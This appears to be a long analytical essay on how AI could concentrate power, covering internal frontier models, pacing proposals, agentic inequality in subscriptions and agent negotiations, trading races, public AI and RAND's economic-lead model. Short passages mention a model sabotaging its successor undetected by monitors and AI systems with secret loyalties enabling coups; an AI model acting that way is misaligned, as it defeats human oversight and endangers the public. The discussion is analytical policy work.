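Leaks would shorten the leader's lead without slowing its research. Employees who change jobs can tell a rival which method worked, and the rival can then skip the experiments that failed. Rivals close behind also have their own agents, so an internal model gives the leader an advantage only to the extent that it is better at research than the best model its rivals can use.

### Why the public may fall further behind

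In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the capability gap between internal and released models to widen by default. Faster progress makes this gap larger even if companies release their models as promptly as before.

Patel also expects the delay to grow. To release a model, a company has to build safeguards, design the product, satisfy its lawyers and make secure arrangements with cloud providers. It also has to train the model on tasks that customers need but that don't help with AI research, such as making slides. This work takes time from building the next model. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs, and a company could avoid the backlash by working in private. Reaching superintelligence first could also be worth far more than selling today's models for a few more months.

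But research on this scale is expensive, and customers help pay for it. If a company withheld its best model and a competitor sold a better model than the company's public one, the company would lose some of those customers. Patel's prediction is therefore most plausible for a company so far ahead that its second-best model beats everyone else's best. If companies are nearly level, competition should keep forcing them to release their best models.

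### A waiting period, with or without release

Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic say they want AI research to go more slowly. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), rejects a complete pause but wants a law that would make developers wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

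Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that the company is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Two groups have estimated what such rules would achieve. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives projections from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's model of AI progress, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent.

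| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI can fully automate AI research (Lifland) | 2 weeks | 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to slow AI down, but somewhat reassuring about concentration of power. If a company loses little by doing its research with a slightly older model, then a rival whose best model is only as good as that older one shouldn't fall behind very quickly.

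In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's promise hopelessly inadequate. Even if dangerous capabilities were six generations of Claude away, six 14-day waits would total only 84 days.

Patel likes Amodei's proposal but would also bar companies from using a model to build its successor until that model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Amodei's rule would let Anthropic wait 90 days and then use a secret model for research indefinitely, while Patel's would force it to choose between keeping the model secret and using it to extend its lead.

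Patel's rule would target compounding but wouldn't end early access, since a company could still keep a model internal and use it for mathematics or business strategy. Voters and governments would also see what AI could do before the next generation arrived, and millions of users could find faults that a company's own tests had missed.

### Misuse, foreign rivals and enforcement

One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that a company that can't control a model well enough for public use certainly shouldn't trust it to build a more powerful one. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a biological weapon, they may also miss it sabotaging its successor.

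This is persuasive when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, but less so when it comes from users. A model that reliably did what its users asked might be fairly safe with a few hundred vetted researchers but very dangerous with millions of strangers, some of whom would spend weeks trying to get around its safeguards. Patel would give companies time to build those safeguards, but the rule would also give them a new reason to hurry, because the 90 days wouldn't start until release.

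Safeguards could also defeat part of the rule's purpose. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign adversaries couldn't use them to catch up during the 90 days. But then domestic rivals couldn't either. The public would get a better assistant, but only the developer could use the model's full research ability once the wait was over. The rule would still slow the leader down, but it would do much less to share the capability that matters most for compounding a lead.

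Foreign developers present a harder problem. A rule that delayed only American companies by four or five months could eliminate their three-month lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, though that lead is probably longer if internal models are counted. Publicly released models are also easier to copy through distillation than internal ones. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

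Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. A domestic rule might be enough for the narrower aim of stopping one company from getting far ahead of its competitors, but it would not stop a foreign company from doing so.

Enforcement would be difficult under either proposal. Companies improve their models continually, and a developer could divide a large advance into small updates that each fall below the legal threshold. Lifland's estimates are based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Inspectors would also have to know what staff were using a model for, because the same agent could repair a company's billing software or its training code.

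Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. METR's assessment suggests that this is feasible, but that if companies could redact the evidence, the public would have to take the evaluators' conclusions largely on trust.

Patel's condition is easier to check in one respect, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but only an insider could confirm that it was the same model the company used for research. A company could also technically comply while charging a prohibitive price or limiting each customer to a few questions a day, so the law would need minimum standards for access.

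### From a private lead to political control

A company with the best AI in the world could still obey the law, pay taxes and lose lawsuits. To turn its technical lead into control over a country, the company or its leaders would have to take over the country's institutions, become rich enough to ignore them, or prevent others from understanding what was happening. 80,000 Hours describes all three routes.

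Today, anyone who wants to take over a government needs soldiers and officials who will obey, but AI systems could replace them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) about AI systems that obey a particular leader rather than the law, systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the most advanced capabilities. Exclusive access also makes secret loyalties more dangerous, because auditors with weaker models would find them harder to detect.

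Seizing one institution wouldn't give anyone control of everything, because even the world's most powerful government doesn't make all the important decisions. A coup would therefore be a step towards extreme concentration of power, but might not lead to it.

Extreme wealth would take longer to build. Suppose a company starts with 1% of the world's output and the rest of the world grows at 3% a year. If the company grows at 20% a year, it will take 30 years to produce as much as everyone else combined. If it doubles in size every year, it will take about seven. No large company has sustained such growth, and the company would need to keep competitors from sharing in the gains and governments from taxing them away. 80,000 Hours adds that the leader in AI could be first to claim vast resources in space, but nobody knows whether it could defend such claims.

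Control over information could help with both. If people relied on AI advisers, a developer could bias the advice in its own favour, perhaps without meaning to. It could also use its best models to lobby each legislator individually, though it isn't clear how much better the models would be than human lobbyists. If progress were very fast, perhaps only people with the newest models could follow events well enough to protect their interests.

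Secrecy alone can leave the public misinformed. In one mild example, the public version of Anthropic's August report stated with more confidence than the private version that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace of research. This falls far short of deliberate manipulation, but voters and legislators can't respond to an acceleration in research they don't know about.

### What might keep a lead from becoming control

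Competing developers are probably the most important check at present. If someone tried to use Anthropic's models to take over a government, models from OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies are nearly as good and could help to expose or resist the attempt. This check would weaken if one company used its internal models to pull far ahead of the others.

Governments also have courts, police and armies, which AI companies lack. In June, a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to disable its two newest models for every customer. But a government strong enough to restrain AI companies could abuse that strength. 80,000 Hours warns that more oversight of companies might make it easier for officials to seize power. Amodei's proposed agency would also be open to abuse if it could make one company wait longer than another.

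Established institutions are hard to overthrow, and mature democracies have almost never had coups. The people who hold power in them will probably resist an attempt to seize power if they notice it in time and still have some means to do so.

Slow deployment might give them that time. A model in a data centre doesn't control any soldiers, and armies and ministries usually take years to buy and test new systems. Each new use outside the company would give somebody a chance to inspect the system or refuse to install it. This protection is weakest against persuasion, because a company could use an internal model to plan a lobbying campaign without asking any government to adopt it.

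## Better and more numerous AI agents for those who can pay

Few people will ever use an internal model, but anyone with a bank card can rent one of the best public ones. Customers still differ in how good their AI is and how much of it they can run. Sharp and colleagues call the resulting gaps in power and outcomes *agentic inequality*. They argue that AI agents could divide people in ways that earlier tools did not, for two reasons.

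AI agents differ from tools like spreadsheets in two ways. First, people can delegate work to them. An accountant with a better spreadsheet works faster but still does the work, while someone who can hand tasks to a hundred agents at once is more like an employer with a hundred staff. Second, agents can compete directly with each other. A buyer's agent may haggle with a seller's, and the result may depend on which agent is better.

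An agent's quality includes its intelligence, speed, reliability and access to outside systems, and these can change separately. For example, falling prices might give everyone an intelligent agent while banks and online platforms still decide whose agents may connect to them. Running more agents helps because they can try several approaches at once, though very similar agents tend to duplicate one another's work.

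Running more agents can also make up for using a weaker model. *Is the cheap model good enough?* (Bennett, 2026) describes a test on 100 hard programming problems. A small Chinese model scored 84.2 on its own and 93.0 in a loop that divided the work between a manager agent and several worker agents. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 90.4 and cost $61.11 per run, compared with $5.76 for the loop. The comparison favors the cheap model because Fable 5 had only one attempt at each problem. Anyone who can afford Fable 5 could also run it in a loop.

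### What $20 a month buys

Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* and OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* give the terms for most of the plans below. The details of ChatGPT Plus come from the journalist James O'Malley.

| Plan | Monthly price | Usage compared with the $20 plan | Best or fastest service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | 1 | Fable costs extra |
| Claude Max | $100 | 5 times | Fable for up to half the weekly limit |
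| Claude Ultra | $200 | 10 times a week | As Max, with no five-hour limit |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | 1 | No Ultrafast mode |
| ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | 5 times | No Ultrafast mode |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | More than Pro 100 | No Ultrafast mode |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | The most of any plan | Ultrafast mode |

Claude subscribers who pay ten times as much get ten times the weekly usage. Those who pay $100 or more also get priority at busy times and early access to new features.

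In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, O'Malley (2026) describes running out of usage on the $20 plan and having to wait hours or even days for more. He could pay $100, but he would have to give up things like Netflix. He worries about how people with less money will manage if AI agents become as necessary as smartphones.

OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, which would pay for a year of Claude Ultra. Over 21 working days, that usage comes to $50,400, or 252 times Ultra's monthly price.

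The difference in actual use is much smaller, because companies sell subscriptions at a loss to attract customers. Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, call the plans heavily subsidised. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, had calculated in June that a subscriber could use $8,000 worth of tokens on a $200 Claude plan. By that estimate, someone who used the whole allowance would get about a sixth as much AI as the OpenAI researcher.

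Subscribers can't count on the subsidy, though. OpenAI recently cut the allowance for new Pro 200 customers without cutting the price, explaining that its models had become more efficient.

Even as prices fall, $100 will still buy more or better AI than $20, so subscribers who spend more will keep their lead for as long as they outspend the others.

### Agents that haggle

If agents bargain for their owners, worse agents could cost people money. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models bargain with one another over real cars, electronic devices and houses. Both agents received the list price. The buyer's agent also received a budget, and the seller's agent received an estimate of the item's wholesale cost. They had up to 30 rounds to agree.

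Zhu and colleagues measured how much using a weak agent costs by comparing 39 sales that every pairing of agents had completed. The strong agent was DeepSeek-R1, and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from list price | Average payment, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 6.1% | The same |
| Weak | Strong | 3.0–5.1% | 1.1–2.1% higher |
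| Strong | Weak | 11.3–17.4% | 6.9–14.1% lower |

A weak agent cost sellers more than it cost buyers. The last column understates the harm to sellers because it measures price rather than profit. A shop with a 20% margin that accepts 14% less for its goods loses 70% of its profit. Consumers mostly buy, so they usually face the smaller loss, except when they sell a car or a house.

The average sale in this comparison was about $1.4 million because the goods included real estate, so the payment figures mostly reflect the most expensive items. GPT-3.5 was also much less capable than DeepSeek-R1, and the gap between today's cheap and expensive plans may be smaller.

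Weak agents also made plain mistakes. The smallest Qwen model went over its budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. But agents with large budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, so their owners got smaller discounts than people with less money.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested whether people notice when they have a worse agent. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Each got $100, and their agents traded for them without further instructions. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or the much smaller Haiku 4.5.

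Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when it sold the same item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

People with the weaker agent barely noticed that they got worse deals. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that chance could easily produce. They may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars, but people who don't notice a bad deal are unlikely to pay for a better agent or complain to a regulator.

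The participants were colleagues trading things they mostly wanted to get rid of, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its better model is worth paying for. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. When researchers reran the markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. But the markets fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about what their owners liked to read, and a more expensive model can't fully make up for that.

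Better models don't always get the larger share of a deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Stronger models created more value for the two sides to share, 98.9% of the maximum compared with 91.0% for the weakest group. But which company made a model was a better predictor of who got the larger share than how strong the model was. When selling to other companies' best models, Alibaba's best model kept only 27% of the gains despite being highly capable, while Google's kept 48%.

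The patience assigned to each agent mattered most. It explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could account for, and changing it costs nothing. However, the agents knew each other's patience, which real opponents might hide or lie about. Liang and Xu also found that the weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A simple program that checked whether a contract was profitable before the agent signed it would prevent most such losses, so people with cheap agents could avoid the worst outcomes without buying better ones.

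### When a better agent pays for itself

Moving from a $20 plan to a $100 plan costs an extra $960 a year. If the better agent saves a fraction s on everything its owner bargains over, the upgrade pays for itself when the owner spends more than

960 / s

on such purchases in a year. With the 2% saving in the first experiment, that is $48,000. With the 12% saving in Anthropic's market, it is $8,000. Few households bargain over $48,000 of purchases in a normal year, but many companies bargain over millions.

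An advantage from better AI agents could compound. A company whose agents save it 2% on $10 million of supplies has $200,000 to spend on better ones, while a household that buys one used car saves almost nothing to reinvest. But the suppliers can upgrade too, and if they do, prices return roughly to where they began and both sides pay more for AI.

The buyer's other choices also limit the loss. A cheap agent that checks ten shops may do better than an expensive one that haggles with a single shop. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) adds that agents could reduce an existing inequality, the power of online platforms over their users. An agent could compare prices across sites or ignore a false warning that only one room is left.

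### Who gains when everyone has the same AI

Even if everyone had the same AI, some people might get more out of it than others. Two well-known early studies offer conflicting evidence on this.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. On average, workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least skilled improved by about 30%, while the most skilled got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The AI had learned from past conversations, including those of the best workers, so it probably passed on their methods to everyone else.

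Nicholas Otis and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, some of whom could ask an AI adviser for help through WhatsApp. They found no clear effect on average performance, but owners who had been doing well before the trial improved by about 15%, while those who had been doing badly got about 8% worse.

The results may differ because the two kinds of work do. A support worker needs an answer that somebody in the company already knows, and soon learns from the customer whether it was right. A business owner may get ten plausible suggestions and has to judge which ones suit their shop and town. If so, AI helps weaker workers most when it can supply the judgement they lack, and may help stronger workers most when users have to judge for themselves. Two studies can't establish this, especially since the Kenyan result depends on comparing subgroups.

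Later trials also had mixed results. In a 2026 paper, Kevin Cui and colleagues combined experiments with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who had an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, and those with less experience gained more. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 very experienced developers working on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. Coding agents have improved a lot since, so experts probably no longer lose time, but the trial still shows that people can misjudge how much AI helps them.

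Those tools assisted people who did most of the work themselves. Sharp and colleagues doubt that the benefit for weaker workers will last when agents take over whole jobs. Workers may then be left only to choose goals and give instructions, and people seem to differ in how well they do that. In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra call this skill "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality.

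Liang and Xu cite a competition with 182,812 negotiations in which skilled participants wrote the agents' instructions, and strategy mattered a great deal. Anthropic's market seems to contradict this, because people who asked for aggressive bargaining did no better, but "be aggressive" is a crude instruction. Equal access to a model may therefore leave large differences between people who know how to use it and people who don't. Those differences might shrink if future agents can ask good questions and work out what their owners need.

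### A race lasting millionths of a second

Financial trading can be a contest that rewards even the smallest advantage. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York, that track the same 500 large American companies, so their prices should move together. When one price moves first, a trader can profit by buying or selling the other investment before its price catches up, but only the fastest trader succeeds.

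In 2010 Spread Networks finished a cable between the two cities at a cost of about $300 million. The cable cut the round-trip time from 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to 13. Within a few years, microwave links were faster still.

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish and colleagues studied opportunities to profit from price differences between one pair of investments. The typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011, while the profit per opportunity hardly changed. Spending on speed had forced traders to be faster to compete, but the fastest could still profit. They estimated that these opportunities were worth about $75 million a year.

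Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured such races in a 2022 study. They used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade, so they could see who lost as well as who won. There was about one race per minute for the shares of each of the largest British companies. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 20% of trading, and the researchers estimated the total at stake in the world's stock markets at $5 billion a year. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

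Hoffman's model of war, in which a ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the resources, can be adapted to show why small leads matter so much here. If one side is s times as good as the other, let

chance of winning = s^r / (s^r + 1),

where r measures how strongly the contest rewards being slightly better. When r is 1, as in Hoffman's model, a side that is 10% better wins 52% of the time. When r is 10, it wins 72% of the time, and when r is 50, more than 99%. Trading races have a very high r. Bargaining seems to have a much lower one, since even the weakest agents usually lost only part of the gains from a sale.

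Exchanges now handle orders one at a time, so the first to arrive gets the trade. Budish and colleagues propose collecting orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matching them all at a single price. A trader with a lead of 10 microseconds would benefit only if the news arrived in the last 10 microseconds of the period, which is one ten-thousandth of the time. Otherwise, several traders would see the news before the deadline and have to compete by offering better prices, which would pass most of the profit to ordinary investors.

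Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that eliminated these races would reduce investors' trading costs by 17%. But exchanges make money by selling faster connections, so they have little reason to adopt it. Taiwan's stock exchange used frequent auctions for years, then switched to continuous trading in 2020.

High-frequency trading also shows that firms can profit from a lead without gaining political control. The same few firms keep winning, and their profits help them buy faster equipment. But they compete with one another, and $5 billion is small compared with the value of world stock markets. Being a microsecond faster at trading doesn't make a firm better at anything else, whereas general-purpose AI might, so the comparison covers only one of AI's dangers.

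### Which uses of AI are contests

Some uses of AI are positional, like trading races, while others are more like literacy. A use is positional if an improvement in everyone else's agents would make yours achieve less.

Trading sharply rewards AI agents that are only slightly better than their rivals. So does competition for concert tickets or for a bargain that only one agent can have. Lawsuits and job applications are also contests, but judges and employers usually reward small advantages less sharply than an exchange does.

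When people use AI to learn a language or understand a diagnosis, other people's progress doesn't hurt them. It may even help, because a better-informed patient needs less of a doctor's time. Applying for a welfare benefit is similar if everyone who qualifies gets paid. But if the fund is fixed and pays the best applications first, applicants compete with each other.

Many uses of AI agents both create value and involve competition. In Liang and Xu's experiment, stronger agents created more value but also competed over how to divide it. Scientists may race to publish a discovery first, but everyone can use it.

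Uses can also change from one kind to the other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will become agent-only where agents are faster or cheaper than people. Someone without an agent could then lose access to a service that once accepted phone calls. Similarly, a town might consult its residents about a new road and receive 50 letters, each of which an official reads. If a developer's agents sent 50,000, residents would need their own agents just to be heard. Sharp and colleagues worry that well-funded groups will overwhelm public consultations in this way. This is one of the more direct ways that owning many agents could bring political influence.

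### Public AI

Sharp and colleagues discuss *universal basic agency*, the idea that justice requires everyone to have an agent good enough to be useful. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who held that people need certain goods, such as income and basic liberties, whatever they want to do with their lives. On this view, an agent could become another such good. Even with universal basic agency, some people could have better agents or more of them.

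The two main ways a government could provide this minimum are paying for private subscriptions and building a public service. Buying a $20-a-month plan for each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $65 billion a year at current prices, which is less than 1% of federal spending. A $200-a-month plan for everyone would cost about $650 billion a year.

No programme could give everyone as much AI as the best-supplied people have. At list prices, giving every American adult as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher uses on working days would cost more than $160 trillion a year, which is more than the world's annual economic output.

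Private subscriptions would give people good models immediately, but they risk dependence on one supplier, which Sharp and colleagues warn could weaken competition and worsen inequality. A voucher that people could spend with any approved company would reduce this risk. A public model would give the government more control, but it might be much worse than commercial ones. In 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model, along with its training data and methods. It is useful for research and for local languages but was never close to the frontier. A government could also run the best open-weight model on public computers. That would avoid the cost of training one and, at current lags, leave users only a few months behind the frontier.

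Public computing power would help researchers and small companies that already know what to do with it, but most people would need a finished agent and some help using it. The Kenyan trial suggests that without such help, some recipients could end up worse off. A public agent would also know a lot about its users, so a government that ran it could spy on them or influence their opinions. An independent provider and the right to switch would be important safeguards.

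A basic agent would do the most good in uses that resemble literacy, such as explaining a contract, filling in a form or checking that a purchase fits within a budget. In those uses, it wouldn't matter much that richer people had something better. In contests, a basic agent would keep people from being helpless but wouldn't make them equal to richer opponents. For example, if the government gave every tenant a better legal agent, landlords could still buy better ones.

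Changing the rules may work better there, as it would in trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that current technical standards let agents find a resource, pay for it and prove who they are, but don't specify who gets it when many agents want it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a fair way to decide. The rich would still have an advantage if agents bid with ordinary money, so the paper suggests giving each person's agent an equal budget of a special currency.

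Other rules could be simpler. A ticket seller could hold a lottery with one entry per verified person instead of selling to whoever arrives first. A court could limit the length of filings so that the side with more agents couldn't overwhelm the other with documents. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* also mentions matching agents only with others of similar ability. This would be harder to apply, because a company could hide how good its agent was, and tenants can't negotiate only with landlords whose agents are no better than their own.

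## RAND's simulation of an AI leader and a follower

Rules can keep a slightly better AI agent from winning every contest, but they wouldn't stop a country that leads in AI from using its gains to extend its lead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) models a leading economy and a follower to find out when such a lead fades and when it keeps growing.

Sytsma uses *decisive economic advantage* to mean a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can't realistically restore the balance in time to matter. Unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, it doesn't require the power to dominate the world. It also depends on whether the lead is growing rather than on its size, so even a small lead may qualify if it keeps growing.

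### Three gaps and how they change

The model tracks how far the leader is ahead in the quality of its technology (x), how widely it uses AI (z) and its hardware for running AI (h). Each gap is a logarithm, so 0 means the two economies are level and 0.69 means the leader has twice as much. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the gap in income per person is y = x + z. A leader whose technology is twice as good and whose AI gives it twice the effective labour therefore has four times the follower's income per person.

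Three equations give the yearly change in each gap:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI helps the leader improve its AI further | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Rate at which a gap in use closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
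| λh | Rate at which a gap in hardware closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader's technology gains from wider use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income increases the hardware gap | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, use and hardware | 0 to 1 |

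If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the gap halves in five years. The first equation contains min(z, h) because an economy learns only from AI that it has the hardware to run. The head starts last 3 to 24 months and then fade, after which the lead continues only if it is self-sustaining.

### When wider use keeps a lead growing

If λx is positive, the technology gap grows by itself, which is the recursive self-improvement that people worry about inside AI companies. But a lead can also grow when λx is negative, through what Sytsma calls a flywheel, in which people use better AI more widely and the experience improves it further.

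Suppose the head start is over and hardware is plentiful. The first two equations become

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z.

For the technology gap to hold steady, learning from use has to make up for what the follower copies, which requires z = −λx·x / β. With that much extra use, the gap in use grows if ρ·x is greater than −λz·z. Substituting for z gives the condition for a growing lead:

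βρ > λx·λz.

The left side is the strength of the loop between use and quality. The right side is the product of the two rates at which the gaps would otherwise close.

If both of those rates are −0.2, the threshold is 0.04. When β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. When both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though each gap would close on its own.

Suppose the leader starts with twice the follower's income, and half of the log gap comes from technology and half from use. In the first of these two cases, the leader's advantage falls to about 1.4-fold after seven years. In the second, the log gap doubles every seven years, so the advantage grows to fourfold after seven years, 16-fold after 14 and 256-fold after 21.

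### When income buys the next lead

Once the leader runs short of hardware, it can use and learn from only as much AI as its hardware can run. This slows the leader down, but a richer economy can also buy hardware faster. The lead then grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

The left side represents income that pays for hardware, which lets the leader use more AI and learn from it. The right side contains the rate at which the technology gap closes and the rate at which the hardware gap closes. The second rate is reduced by μ because extra hardware raises income, which helps pay for more hardware.

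With λx and λh both at −0.2, the condition becomes

μ > 0.04 / (β + 0.2).

When β is 0.3, μ has to exceed 0.08, which on Sytsma's scale means spending about 8% of national income on AI hardware every year. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was about 0.4% of world output. Even if β were 1, the top of its range, the leader would have to spend more than 3%. This loop therefore requires either a very large investment or a technology gap that closes slowly.

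Slow investment delays the income gap but doesn't prevent either loop. Even if companies take years to build the factories and equipment that better AI makes worthwhile, the condition for a growing lead stays the same.

### The results of 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. Investment responded quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half. Each run covered 20 years, and Sytsma separately counted the runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

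To reach that extreme threshold, a leader that started level with the follower would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. If it then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's whole income. By comparison, the industrial revolution and the two centuries that followed increased the ratio of Britain's income per person to Mali's only fivefold, from about 5 in 1800 to about 25 today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026).

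These are the results for quick investment:

| Head start | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Lead reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether a lead grows, but it makes an extreme lead more likely within 20 years. The pattern is similar when investment is slow, with 38.8% of runs reaching the 100-fold mark after a 3-month head start and 58.4% after a 24-month one.

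Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing technology, meaning a positive λx. Another 80 runs reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and two through the flywheel alone. An article-length summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and about 14.5 years without it.

Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. *Denial* means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its construction of data centres. *Containment* means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often these measures kept the gap below 100-fold in runs where it would otherwise have reached that level.

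| Measures | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial began earlier, it averted about 25% of the extreme outcomes with self-reinforcing technology. Sytsma concludes that acting early can matter more than acting forcefully.

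It is hard to see how a follower would carry out such a policy, though, since leaders usually impose export controls on their rivals. A country with a fifth of the leader's income would need to control something the leader couldn't replace, as the Netherlands does through ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma doesn't present these results as forecasts, and the chosen ranges explain much of them. λx is drawn evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about 62.5% of runs, and a positive λx always makes the lead grow in this model. The hardware condition fails in a little over half of the remaining draws, or about 20% of the total, which is almost exactly the share of runs in which the lead faded.

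About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, meaning self-reinforcing technology, and 1,942 of these, or 78%, reached the 100-fold mark. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. Someone who accepted all the other ranges would therefore expect an extreme lead about 13% of the time if they thought there was a 10% chance of self-reinforcing technology, and about 42% of the time if they thought the chance was 50%. The summary article's claim that such outcomes "do not require exceptional assumptions" is too strong, because they are rare without self-reinforcing technology, and people disagree about whether to expect it.

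The upper limit for λx is itself a rough guess. Progress in AI software has been worth a doubling of computing power every six months, or about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automated research would make this progress four times as fast, that half of it would improve the economy's technology and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress would escape copying:

0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.5.

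But this is the amount the technology gap would widen in a year, whereas λx is that amount divided by the size of the gap. The two are equal only when x is 1, when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

The range for β also seems generous. With β at 1, a leader that got twice as much effective labour from using AI would double its relative advantage in technology every year from experience alone. Singapore's case shows that heavy use of AI doesn't make a country a leading developer. Much of the learning goes to the company that owns the AI model rather than to the country where people use it, but Sytsma's model treats developer and users as one economy.

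Denial's poor results depend partly on how strong it is assumed to be. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, which would make only 12% of the positive values in the range negative. This is close to the 11.5% of extreme outcomes that it averted. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would presumably work better.

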